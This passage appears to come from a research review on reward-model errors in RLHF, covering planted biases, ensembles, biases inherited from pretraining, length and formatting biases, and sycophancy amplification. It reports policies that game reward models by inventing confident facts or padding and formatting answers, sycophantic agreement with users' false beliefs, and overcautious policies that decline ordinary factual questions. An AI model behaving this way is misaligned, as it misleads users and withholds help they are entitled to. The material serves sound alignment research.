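A reward model can also learn a pattern that happens to accompany good answers. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) planted such patterns in preference data to compare a conventional reward model, which outputs a score, with a judge that writes out its reasons before choosing between two answers. They started with mathematics problems on which the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one wrong. To create a verbosity bias, they appended to each correct answer a GPT-4o restatement that added no information. To create a format bias,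 they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers in a more conversational style and the wrong ones in a more formal style. They varied the share of the training data that carried the bias, then tested the models on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the bias reversed, where the wrong answers were the padded or conversational ones.

The judge did better than the scoring model when the training data were biased. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge using the language model's existing ability to write, while the scoring model needs a new output layer trained from scratch. Writing reasons also helped. On the reversed pairs, a version of the judge that gave only a verdict fell significantly behind the one that wrote reasons once more than 20% of the training data carried the format bias, or more than 33% carried the verbosity bias. The two versions performed about equally on ordinary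 pairs, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the difference.

All the labels in this experiment were correct. The bias was in the answers, so a model that learned to reward padding was making a mistake that wasn't in the labels. The result is therefore evidence about errors that only the reward model makes, and it doesn't show that written reasons protect against wrong labels.

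Judges trained to write out their reasoning might still inherit raters' blind spots. Ye and colleagues sampled several written judgments for each pair of answers, marked those whose verdict matched the human preference as good and the others as bad, and trained the judge to favour the good ones. If raters wrongly preferred a polished answer, a judgment against it that pointed out its error would be marked as bad.

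One of the paper's examples looks like such a case. The question is what date falls 30 days before 12 August 2021. One answer gives 13 July with an explanation, and the other gives only 12 July. The judge chose 13 July, and the paper marks that choice as incorrect, although 13 July is the right date for the question as printed. A translation slip or clerical error could explain this single example, but training the judge on a wrong label would teach it the label's mistake.

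### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores, which researchers call an ensemble. The hope is that a policy that fools one model will not fool the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse when this works. If J models have errors of equal variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, then the variance of the averaged error is

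σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging four models with independent errors (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to a quarter of a single model's. With ρ = 0.5, averaging four models leaves 62.5% of the variance, and averaging a hundred leaves 50.5%. The variance never falls below ρσ², however many models a developer adds.

Each reward model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging J models divides the variance of the individual parts by J and leaves the shared part unchanged. Reward models fitted to the same preference data all learn from the same raters, so the raters' blind spots belong mostly to the shared part. An ensemble therefore protects mainly against reward-model errors that the raters don't share and that differ between members. Afrin and Shihab, summarizing earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, note that ensembles worked better when their members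 differed before reward-model training began, and that policies could still exploit the failures common to all members.

Best-of-N then favors answers whose scores are inflated by the remaining error. Under the paper's assumptions, and if the models have no constant bias on the prompt, the winning score overstates the answer's quality by at most √(2v ln N) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. With N = 32 and σ = 1, the limit is 2.6 for one model. With ρ = 0.5, it falls to 2.1 for four models and 1.9 for a hundred.

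Researchers have used disagreement among the models to choose which answers to send to human raters. But disagreement comes from the part of each model's error that the others don't share, which averaging already reduces. When all the models make the same mistake, they agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can never be detected from the scores alone. For example, if every model gives an extra point to answers with invented references, the scores are exactly the same as they would be if those answers really were a point better. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

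In Afrin and Shihab's test with real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and random noise in that reference judge is indistinguishable from an error that all four share. The choice of reference judge also matters a good deal. Two candidates from different model families had a rank correlation with each other of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need preference models.

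For a firmer test, they used school mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each problem, and the ensemble chose one. Choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer on about 10% of 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). More complex ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on the plain average. The gain is real but small, and it comes from one task and a model whose individual attempts were correct only 3% of the time.

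### Errors from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it has leanings before it is trained on any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for these leanings by having reward models score every item in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Earlier work had found that two models trained by the same developer on the same preference data gave their highest scores to different words: the one built on Google's Gemma favored variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

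The researchers tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions, using word lists from psychology. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The word probabilities of the underlying language models showed the same difference, including in versions that had only been pretrained.

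To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings. The difference between the two was largest at the start, narrowed, and then settled about a third of the way through training without closing. They tried datasets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, and it took roughly 100,000 to largely offset the difference. Even then, models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models. Another developer's pair of reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved features of the base model.

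Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, so these are differences in values, not clearly errors. But when two reward models fitted to the same labels disagree, at most one of them can match the raters, so at least some of the difference comes from something other than the labels. Christian and colleagues studied mainly one-word answers and trained no policies against their reward models. It is uncertain whether the leaning would persist in a long answer to a practical question, although they cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

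Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained reward models from different pretraining families on a shared pool of comparisons labelled by two larger reward models. For the main experiments they chose a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model that each predicted 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly. They optimised small Qwen and Llama policies against each one, then asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

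The two reward models were equally accurate but had very different faults. The Qwen reward model scored confident, detailed answers higher, and the policies trained against it invented facts in 97% to 100% of these tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama reward model scored answers that looked diligent higher. The policies trained against it invented facts in only 17% and 30% of the tests, but they also failed to answer 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how the user could look up the answer instead.

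Pretraining may not account for the whole difference. The Qwen model learned more from the same data, so the researchers matched the two models by training it on only 3,000 comparisons, against 20,000 for the Llama model. Its preference for invented detail could come partly from having seen fewer examples.

Fresh human comparisons would probably correct the Llama model's fault, since people who ask for a date will notice if they get advice on searching an archive instead. But they might not correct the bias toward invented detail, because it falls in the raters' blind spot even if it came from pretraining rather than from them.

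## Length, lists, jargon and vagueness: reward models compared with human judges

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed reward models and people the same pairs of answers to test whether the models overrate some kinds of answer more than people do. They compared the two on five features of chatbot prose: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness.

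### The same pairs for people and models

Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so an apparent preference for long answers may really be a preference for the research that makes them long. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used counterfactual pairs, in which two answers to the same question differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Each pair consists of the two rewrites, so both answers carry the marks GPT-4o leaves on any text it rewrites.

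The questions used to test length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. To test agreement, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the majority set the human verdict. Four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, then scored the same pairs.

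In the paper, a model's skew is the share of pairs in which it gives the answer with the feature a higher score, and its miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's.

| Feature | People chose the answer with the feature | Reward models scored it higher | Models and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% (implied by the average) |
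| Lists | about as often as the models | 89.5% | about 15% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly less often | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% | over 50% |

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement on each feature depends partly on how lopsided the choices are. If two judges each pick the list about 90% of the time, they will disagree on only about 19% of pairs even if their choices are otherwise unrelated, so the observed 15% is only modestly better than chance. For jargon, unrelated choices at the measured rates would produce disagreement on 49% of pairs. The actual figure was above 50%, so the human verdict on a jargon pair did not help predict the models' verdict. For agreement with the user, the overall rates nearly match, but the verdicts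 on individual pairs often differ.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general-purpose language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the pairs. The models chose the agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. A laboratory that replaced its raters with one of these models would therefore get judgments that favor agreement more than the raters' did.

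The pairs do not perfectly isolate the feature being tested. In the paper's illustration of length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol, so it is more technical and makes new claims as well as being longer. The paper also prints the instruction for removing agreeable language in place of the one for removing list formatting, probably through a copying error.

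The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged them, while crowdworkers judged the other features. The result shows that reward models favor vague answers more than experts do. Ordinary raters might favor them too, in which case the models make the same error as the people who usually supply preference data.

### What a faithful copy would score

Skew and miscalibration both count winners, so even a reward model that has copied its raters exactly can look bad on both. If 60% of raters prefer the answer with the feature on every pair, such a model has a skew of 100%, while a majority of three raters picks that answer with probability

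0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

or about 65% of the time. The model would seem to have a taste for the feature 35 points stronger than people's, and a miscalibration of 35%. That is not far below the 39.4% that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

This objection applies only where the models lean further in the direction people already lean. On lists, the models leaned the same way as people, but no further. On length, people chose the shorter answer in about two thirds of pairs, so a faithful copy should have chosen the longer answer even less often than people did. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs. With 89 usable pairs, the human figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, which isn't enough to explain the difference. On jargon, the models were nearly evenly split, while people were four to one against it.

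A reward model that faithfully copies raters could explain the length result only if raters' leanings vary from pair to pair. If raters very slightly preferred the longer answer on 60% of pairs and strongly disliked it on the rest, majorities of three would pick it about a third of the time, while a perfect model would pick it 60% of the time. But strong dislikes should produce many unanimous verdicts, and raters agreed less on length than on any other feature. Their agreement score was 71.9%, on a scale that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would score 75%, or a little less if some of them answered "tie", as the crowdworkers could.

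That low agreement also undermines the miscalibration figures for length and for agreement with the user (74.1%). If raters leaned the same way on every length pair, a second panel of three would contradict the first on about 45% of pairs, and the reward models contradicted raters no more often than that. The difference between people's and models' preference rates is therefore better evidence of amplification than the rate at which they disagreed.

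Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between the amount of a feature and the verdict. Averaged over the features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but this ratio ignores the signs. Noise in the human verdicts pulls their correlation toward zero, which exaggerates the ratio but doesn't explain why the signs differ.

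A fairer test would compare the reward models' average predicted probabilities with the share of individual votes. This would require no new labels, but it would work only if the scores were on the scale that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

### Where the models' tastes came from

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 comparisons. In a sample of 2,500, when only one answer was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time, and when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. A model that picked lists in 89.5% of counterfactual pairs may therefore have learned only the preference in its data, which looks stronger when measured by counting wins.

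The result for jargon is harder to interpret. In the training data the answer with jargon usually won, but people mostly rejected jargon when it was added to an otherwise similar answer. One explanation is that technical words often accompany expert answers, and the reward models learned to reward the words themselves. Length, vagueness and agreement with the user each had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the judges' verdicts. A simple imbalance in the training labels therefore does not explain why the models favor length more than the judges do. That difference may come from pretraining, which was the source of some of the preferences that Christian and colleagues found.

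Bharadwaj and colleagues call the winning answers in their training data, Skywork, "human-chosen". But Skywork combines several existing datasets, including HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard, and they don't say what share of the labels came from people. If AI judges supplied many of the labels, the reward models may differ from people because they copied those judges. The experiment also can't show how much the models amplified their own raters' preferences, because it compares them with new human judges. Measuring that would require the same group to label the training data and judge the test pairs.

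AI judges seem to prefer formatting such as bold text more strongly than human judges do. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared winning and losing answers in several preference datasets. Among about 50,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, 7.6% of winning answers contained bold text, against 4.5% of losing ones. In a dataset that GPT-4 judged, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The answers in the two datasets came from different models, so the comparison is rough. People's preference for longer answers also varies between datasets. Winning answers on Chatbot Arena averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. But in HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic published, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that winning answers were barely longer, averaging 956 characters against 940.

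Zhang and colleagues also measured how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They took a large set of comparisons that GPT-4 had labelled and removed every pair in which either answer used the format being tested. Then they added a few pairs in which the two answers were identical except for the format, always marking the formatted one as the winner. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs of the same kind.

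| Share of added pairs favouring lists | Test pairs where the list scored higher |
|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The 0.14% amounts to 100 pairs at most. For bold text, the rate rose from 57.5% with no added pairs to 88.0% at 0.70%.

Every label the reward models saw on lists favoured the list, so the models did not exaggerate those labels. The experiment shows that a large dataset does not prevent a bias towards a feature when few of its comparisons involve that feature. One annotator can produce a hundred labels in an afternoon, so a single person's taste for lists could become a reward model's general preference, without the averaging over many raters that might smooth over a blind spot.

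Policies exploited the reward models' learned preference for lists and bold text. Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already used both often, and it used them more after training with any of four reward models. One of these was trained on the filtered data with no added pairs, so removing the format from the preference data did not prevent the increase. They then started from a plainer version of the model and compared two training schedules. The increase was limited when the policy answered all the prompts once and the reward model labelled the answers in one batch, but lists and bold text became considerably more common when the policy repeatedly wrote new answers for the reward model to score.

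### Length without a reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy on preference data directly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method, training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. A reward is still implicit in the result. Rearranging the exponential tilt shows that, up to a constant for each prompt, an answer's implicit reward is

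τ × ln(trained probability / starting probability)

where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters in this way on the Reddit summary comparisons. They then measured how much of the variation in the logarithm above could be predicted from an answer's length alone.

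Length explained much more for the smallest policy than for the two larger ones, and more when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to move, relies on the simplest features that predict preference. By the same reasoning, small reward models should reward length itself, and larger ones should pick up more of what raters were looking for.

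The policies also over-optimised, as those in the reward-model studies did. As Rafailov and colleagues relaxed the KL penalty, the policies' win rate against human-written summaries rose and then fell. With loose penalties, most policies did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and the smallest began to decline almost at once. A correction for length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse, so the policies were exploiting more than length. GPT-4 was the judge throughout, and it favours long and formatted answers, so these win rates may understate how much a human reader would have minded the extra length.

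### Reward models that penalise length

Developers have known about length bias for years, and the strongest recent reward models no longer show it in its old form. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and an older one built on the text encoder DeBERTa. The test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of ordinary length, a wrong answer of about the same length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordier versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the original correct answers. A model that rewards correctness rather than length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it scores.

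The older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but often scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several of the newer models were more likely to favour the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The 60.1% that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured therefore describes a particular set of models, and not every reward model favours long answers.

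All five models, however, usually scored a wrong answer higher than the same answer with a statement of uncertainty at the start. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues had no human judges for these pairs, so they could compare the models only with the correct answers. If raters also mark down hedged answers, as seems likely, the models have inherited a blind spot, but the experiment can't show whether they did or developed the fault on their own.

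### Repairs and what they displaced

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with more counterfactual data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. For lists and jargon they mixed in some ordinary comparisons. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

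Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement with people fell by 22.7 and 17.0 points. These are the only two changes whose 95% intervals exclude zero. On length, the models chose the longer answer 15.2 points less often, but disagreement fell by only 3.4 points (the interval runs from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0). They often chose the shorter answer on pairs where people did not. On lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The added data always put the feature in the losing answer, which trains the models to penalize it. People generally liked the lists, so this training moved the models away from human judgments.

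Removing every pair that contained bold text or a list did not work well either. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their data, and the reward model became noticeably worse. They had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one trained to track the format and one trained to be uncorrelated with it. Using only the second score reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% of test pairs to 54.0%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. In the same paper, a model that its developers had fine-tuned to remove other biases preferred lists in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5% before the fine-tuning.

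Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activations for wordy answers and for concise ones, took the difference as the direction that represents wordiness, and removed it before the model computed its score. The method required few resources and did little harm to general accuracy. When they used the edited model to choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach failed to correct the model's bias toward agreeing with the user, because removing the tendency to endorse wrong suggestions also removed some of the credit for endorsing right ones.

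An overlapping group of researchers then asked, in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), what happens to a policy when its developers correct one bias at a time. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against a strong reward model, subtracting a penalty for every token. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. TriviaQA accuracy and confidence did not change when the team trained without the penalty, so ordinary RLHF was not the cause.

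Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedges add words and earn little reward, so a policy that has to save words will drop them early. This explanation fits the preference for confident wrong answers that Fein and colleagues found. But expressed confidence rose by only 0.04, a smaller change than the loss of accuracy. Some of that loss might have come from brevity itself, if the shorter answers left out reasoning that the model needed to reach the right fact. The result comes from one small policy and one reward model, though the team repeated each run with four random seeds.

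They also re-examined a published correction that estimates how reward rises with length across many prompts and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. However, best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose that essay questions draw long answers with high scores, and quick factual questions draw short answers with low scores. Reward and length will then be correlated overall even if they are uncorrelated within each question, and subtracting the trend will create a bias against long answers. After the correction, all four leading reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On the mathematics problems, the corrected models gave higher rewards to longer answers.

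The repair passed its own test by a wide margin, but its effect on quality was mixed. Under best-of-N, the win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its starting level for two of the reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points for one.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether correcting a reward model has removed a bias or replaced it with another. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting policies. After optimisation, one policy is better with no new bias, one is better but has a different bias, one has a different bias and is no better, and one is worse with no new bias. The test scores are identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. The outcomes differ because the test set represents some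 policies' answers better than others. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to optimise a policy against the corrected reward model, then measure the quality of its answers and the features that the correction did not target. Of the 30 published corrections the team surveyed, 12 reported better answers from an optimised policy without reporting what happened to other biases, and none gave all the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced.

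## Agreement with a user's mistaken belief

An assistant is sycophantic when it endorses a user's false belief instead of correcting it. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose agreeable answers about as often as people did, but the questions in that test expressed opinions, and agreeing with an opinion need not be a mistake. Questions that contain a false belief have a right answer, so researchers can trace the error from raters' choices to the reward model and then to the optimised policy.

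### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user doubted an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

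To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the team analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight the regression gives that feature. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so the regression is in effect a small reward model with an interpretable score.

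The regression predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of comparisons outside its training data. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, did so in about 72%, so the extra capacity added almost no accuracy. The two models may still rely on different features.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's stated or implied beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. A 6-point effect, from 50% to 56%, corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, which at β = 5 would more than triple the odds of an agreeing answer against an otherwise identical one.

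These results don't yet establish a blind spot, because many beliefs that users express are true, and a good answer agrees with them. GPT-4 also judged which answer was more truthful, so whenever a persuasive falsehood fooled both GPT-4 and the rater, the regression would have attributed the win to truthfulness.

### Misconceptions of rising difficulty

For a cleaner test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. They sorted them into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. They compared three kinds of answer: a bare one-sentence correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph defending the false belief.

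The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers then compared each explained correction with the falsehood, without looking anything up. They also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

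People and the reward model thus did worse in the same place, as one would expect if the reward model had learned the raters' error. It is harder to say whether the model leaned further toward the falsehoods than people did. The team had improved each falsehood by drawing 4,096 drafts and keeping the one that a related reward model scored highest, but did nothing similar for the corrections, so the falsehoods were unusually likely to score well with a reward model. The 95% figure is even weaker evidence that the model leaned further, because a reader might also prefer a full paragraph to "I don't think that's right", and the crowdworkers never judged that pairing.

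The hardest level also contains some debatable claims, such as that we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the 266 statements may be true and recommend a larger, more thoroughly fact-checked dataset for a definitive test.

### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy as they optimised against this reward model: praising an argument more when the user claims to like it, adopting an answer the user suggests, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. With best-of-N sampling, for N up to 32, the model adopted suggested answers and repeated mistakes about poems less often. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeated mistakes about poems and biased feedback on arguments became more common. In a run against an older reward model with 52 billion parameters,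 biased feedback and adoption of suggested answers increased, while repeated mistakes about poems showed no clear trend.

One form of sycophancy therefore increased under one method of optimising for the reward and decreased under the other. The starting policies and prompts differed, and reinforcement learning may also have changed the policy much more than the other method did. Sharma and colleagues leave the cause open. They note that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed, but that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it.

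They also made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model without retraining it. Before each conversation the model scored, they inserted an exchange in which the user asked for accuracy above all and the assistant promised to ignore the user's mistakes. Best-of-N with this version consistently selected less sycophantic answers than best-of-N with the original. The network could evidently detect more accurate answers, but its ordinary score gave too little weight to accuracy. This method requires developers to know which blind spot to name in the inserted exchange.

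In a harsher test, the team instructed a policy to argue for the misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each prompt and let different reward models choose one. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have chosen a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time. So on roughly half of these prompts, at least one answer corrected the user and the reward model chose one that didn't. Because the policy had been told to argue for the misconceptions, some of those corrections may have been poorly written. Across all the misconceptions, selecting answers with the reward model still reduced sycophancy, but by much less than a good filter would have.

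### The condition for agreement to rise

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of why agreement sometimes rises and sometimes falls. Take one prompt that contains a false belief, and let A equal 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Under the exponential tilt, which gives each answer the weight exp(βr), they prove that

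change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting policy's answers, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the same answers. In words, optimisation increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weight exp(βr) than correcting ones. If p is the starting agreement rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of the agreeing and the correcting answers, the right-hand side equals

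p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × reward tilt

The reward tilt is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if the tilt is positive and falls if it is negative. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the policy's initial probability of agreeing, so it is small when the policy starts out almost always correcting the user.

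Shapira and colleagues then trace the tilt back to the raters. Only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer, record a direct choice between agreement and correction. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the developers have unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the reward tilt equals B. The reward model then reproduces the raters' leaning unchanged.

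Real raters may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which case the raters' statistic and the tilt of the fitted scores can differ. In the paper's constructed example with four answers, raters prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. The raters' statistic leans toward agreement, at 0.32, but the best-fitting scores lean slightly toward correction, at −0.07. The paper also shows that if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a uniform 60% preference for agreement guarantees a positive tilt as long as the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

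### A 60% preference under optimisation

Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of all pairs where one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it, and that the starting policy agrees in 10% of its answers. A reward model that matches the raters' preferences exactly scores agreeing answers ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 higher than correcting ones. Optimisation at strength β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. At β = 5, the odds rise from 1:9 to 7.6:9, so the policy agrees 46% of the time.

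The same arithmetic applies when raters choose the agreeing answer only 40% of the time. Optimisation then divides the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, and the policy agrees far less than 40% of the time. The last column below shows the average agreement rate if raters favour agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the other 65%.

| β | Policy agrees, where 60% of raters prefer agreement | Policy agrees, where 40% of raters prefer agreement | Average over both kinds of prompt |
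|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 46% | 1% | 17% |
| 10 | 87% | 0.2% | 30% |

At β = 10, the policy agrees with a false belief 87% of the time when 60% of raters favour agreement, even though the reward model matches their preference exactly. Where 60% favour correction, optimisation nearly eliminates the error that the other 40% make. Averaged over all prompts, raters choose the agreeing answer only 47% of the time, yet optimisation triples the policy's overall agreement rate. The policy started at 10% agreement, so its rate could fall by at most 10 points where raters favour correction but rise by as much as 90 where they favour agreement. The increase does not appear under weak optimisation, and at β = 1 average agreement falls slightly.

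A low starting rate delays the effect without removing it. A policy that agrees in only one answer in a thousand would, with the 60% preference, agree about 5% of the time at β = 10. A KL penalty may not protect much either. Going from 10% to 87% agreement takes a divergence of only 1.6 nats, less than the 3.8 nats that Stiennon and colleagues measured under the stronger of two penalties in their summarisation work. A real policy also changes in many other ways, though, and those changes use up some of the divergence that the penalty allows.

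Best-of-N amplifies the raters' preference more in this example. If every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correcting one, best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever its draws include one. If 10% of the model's answers agree to begin with, that happens 57% of the time at N = 8 and 97% at N = 32. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a 51% preference among raters would give the same result as a 60% preference. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, and agreement would rise more slowly.

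### Why a majority is not enough

Raters can prefer agreement in most mixed pairs and still produce a reward model with a tilt toward correction. Suppose that nine agreeing answers in ten win 60% of their comparisons with corrections. The tenth endorses the belief so crudely that raters choose it only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the mixed-pair statistic is

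0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = 0.365 − 0.460 = −0.095

In the Bradley-Terry model, losing 99% of the time implies a very large score gap, and this one penalty outweighs nine modest bonuses. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist no matter how large the majority for agreement is.

This helps developers little if they optimise hard. In this example, weak optimisation reduces agreement, but only up to a β of about 0.1. Beyond that, agreement rises because the policy has mostly dropped the crude answers and gives more of the other agreeing answers, which raters like. At β = 5, a policy that began by agreeing 10% of the time would agree 43% of the time, almost as often as if the crude answers had never existed.

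A few extreme scores among the corrections can reverse the direction too. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 4, perhaps because they are exceptionally clear. The average reward strongly favours agreement, at 1 against 0.04, and at β = 1 the policy's agreement rate rises from 10% to 16%. But exp(βr) grows so quickly that once β passes about 1.45, the rare high-scoring corrections push the agreement rate below 10%, and at β = 3 it is about 0.1%. With the two groups swapped, a few very highly rewarded flattering answers could make the policy sycophantic even though the average reward favours correction.

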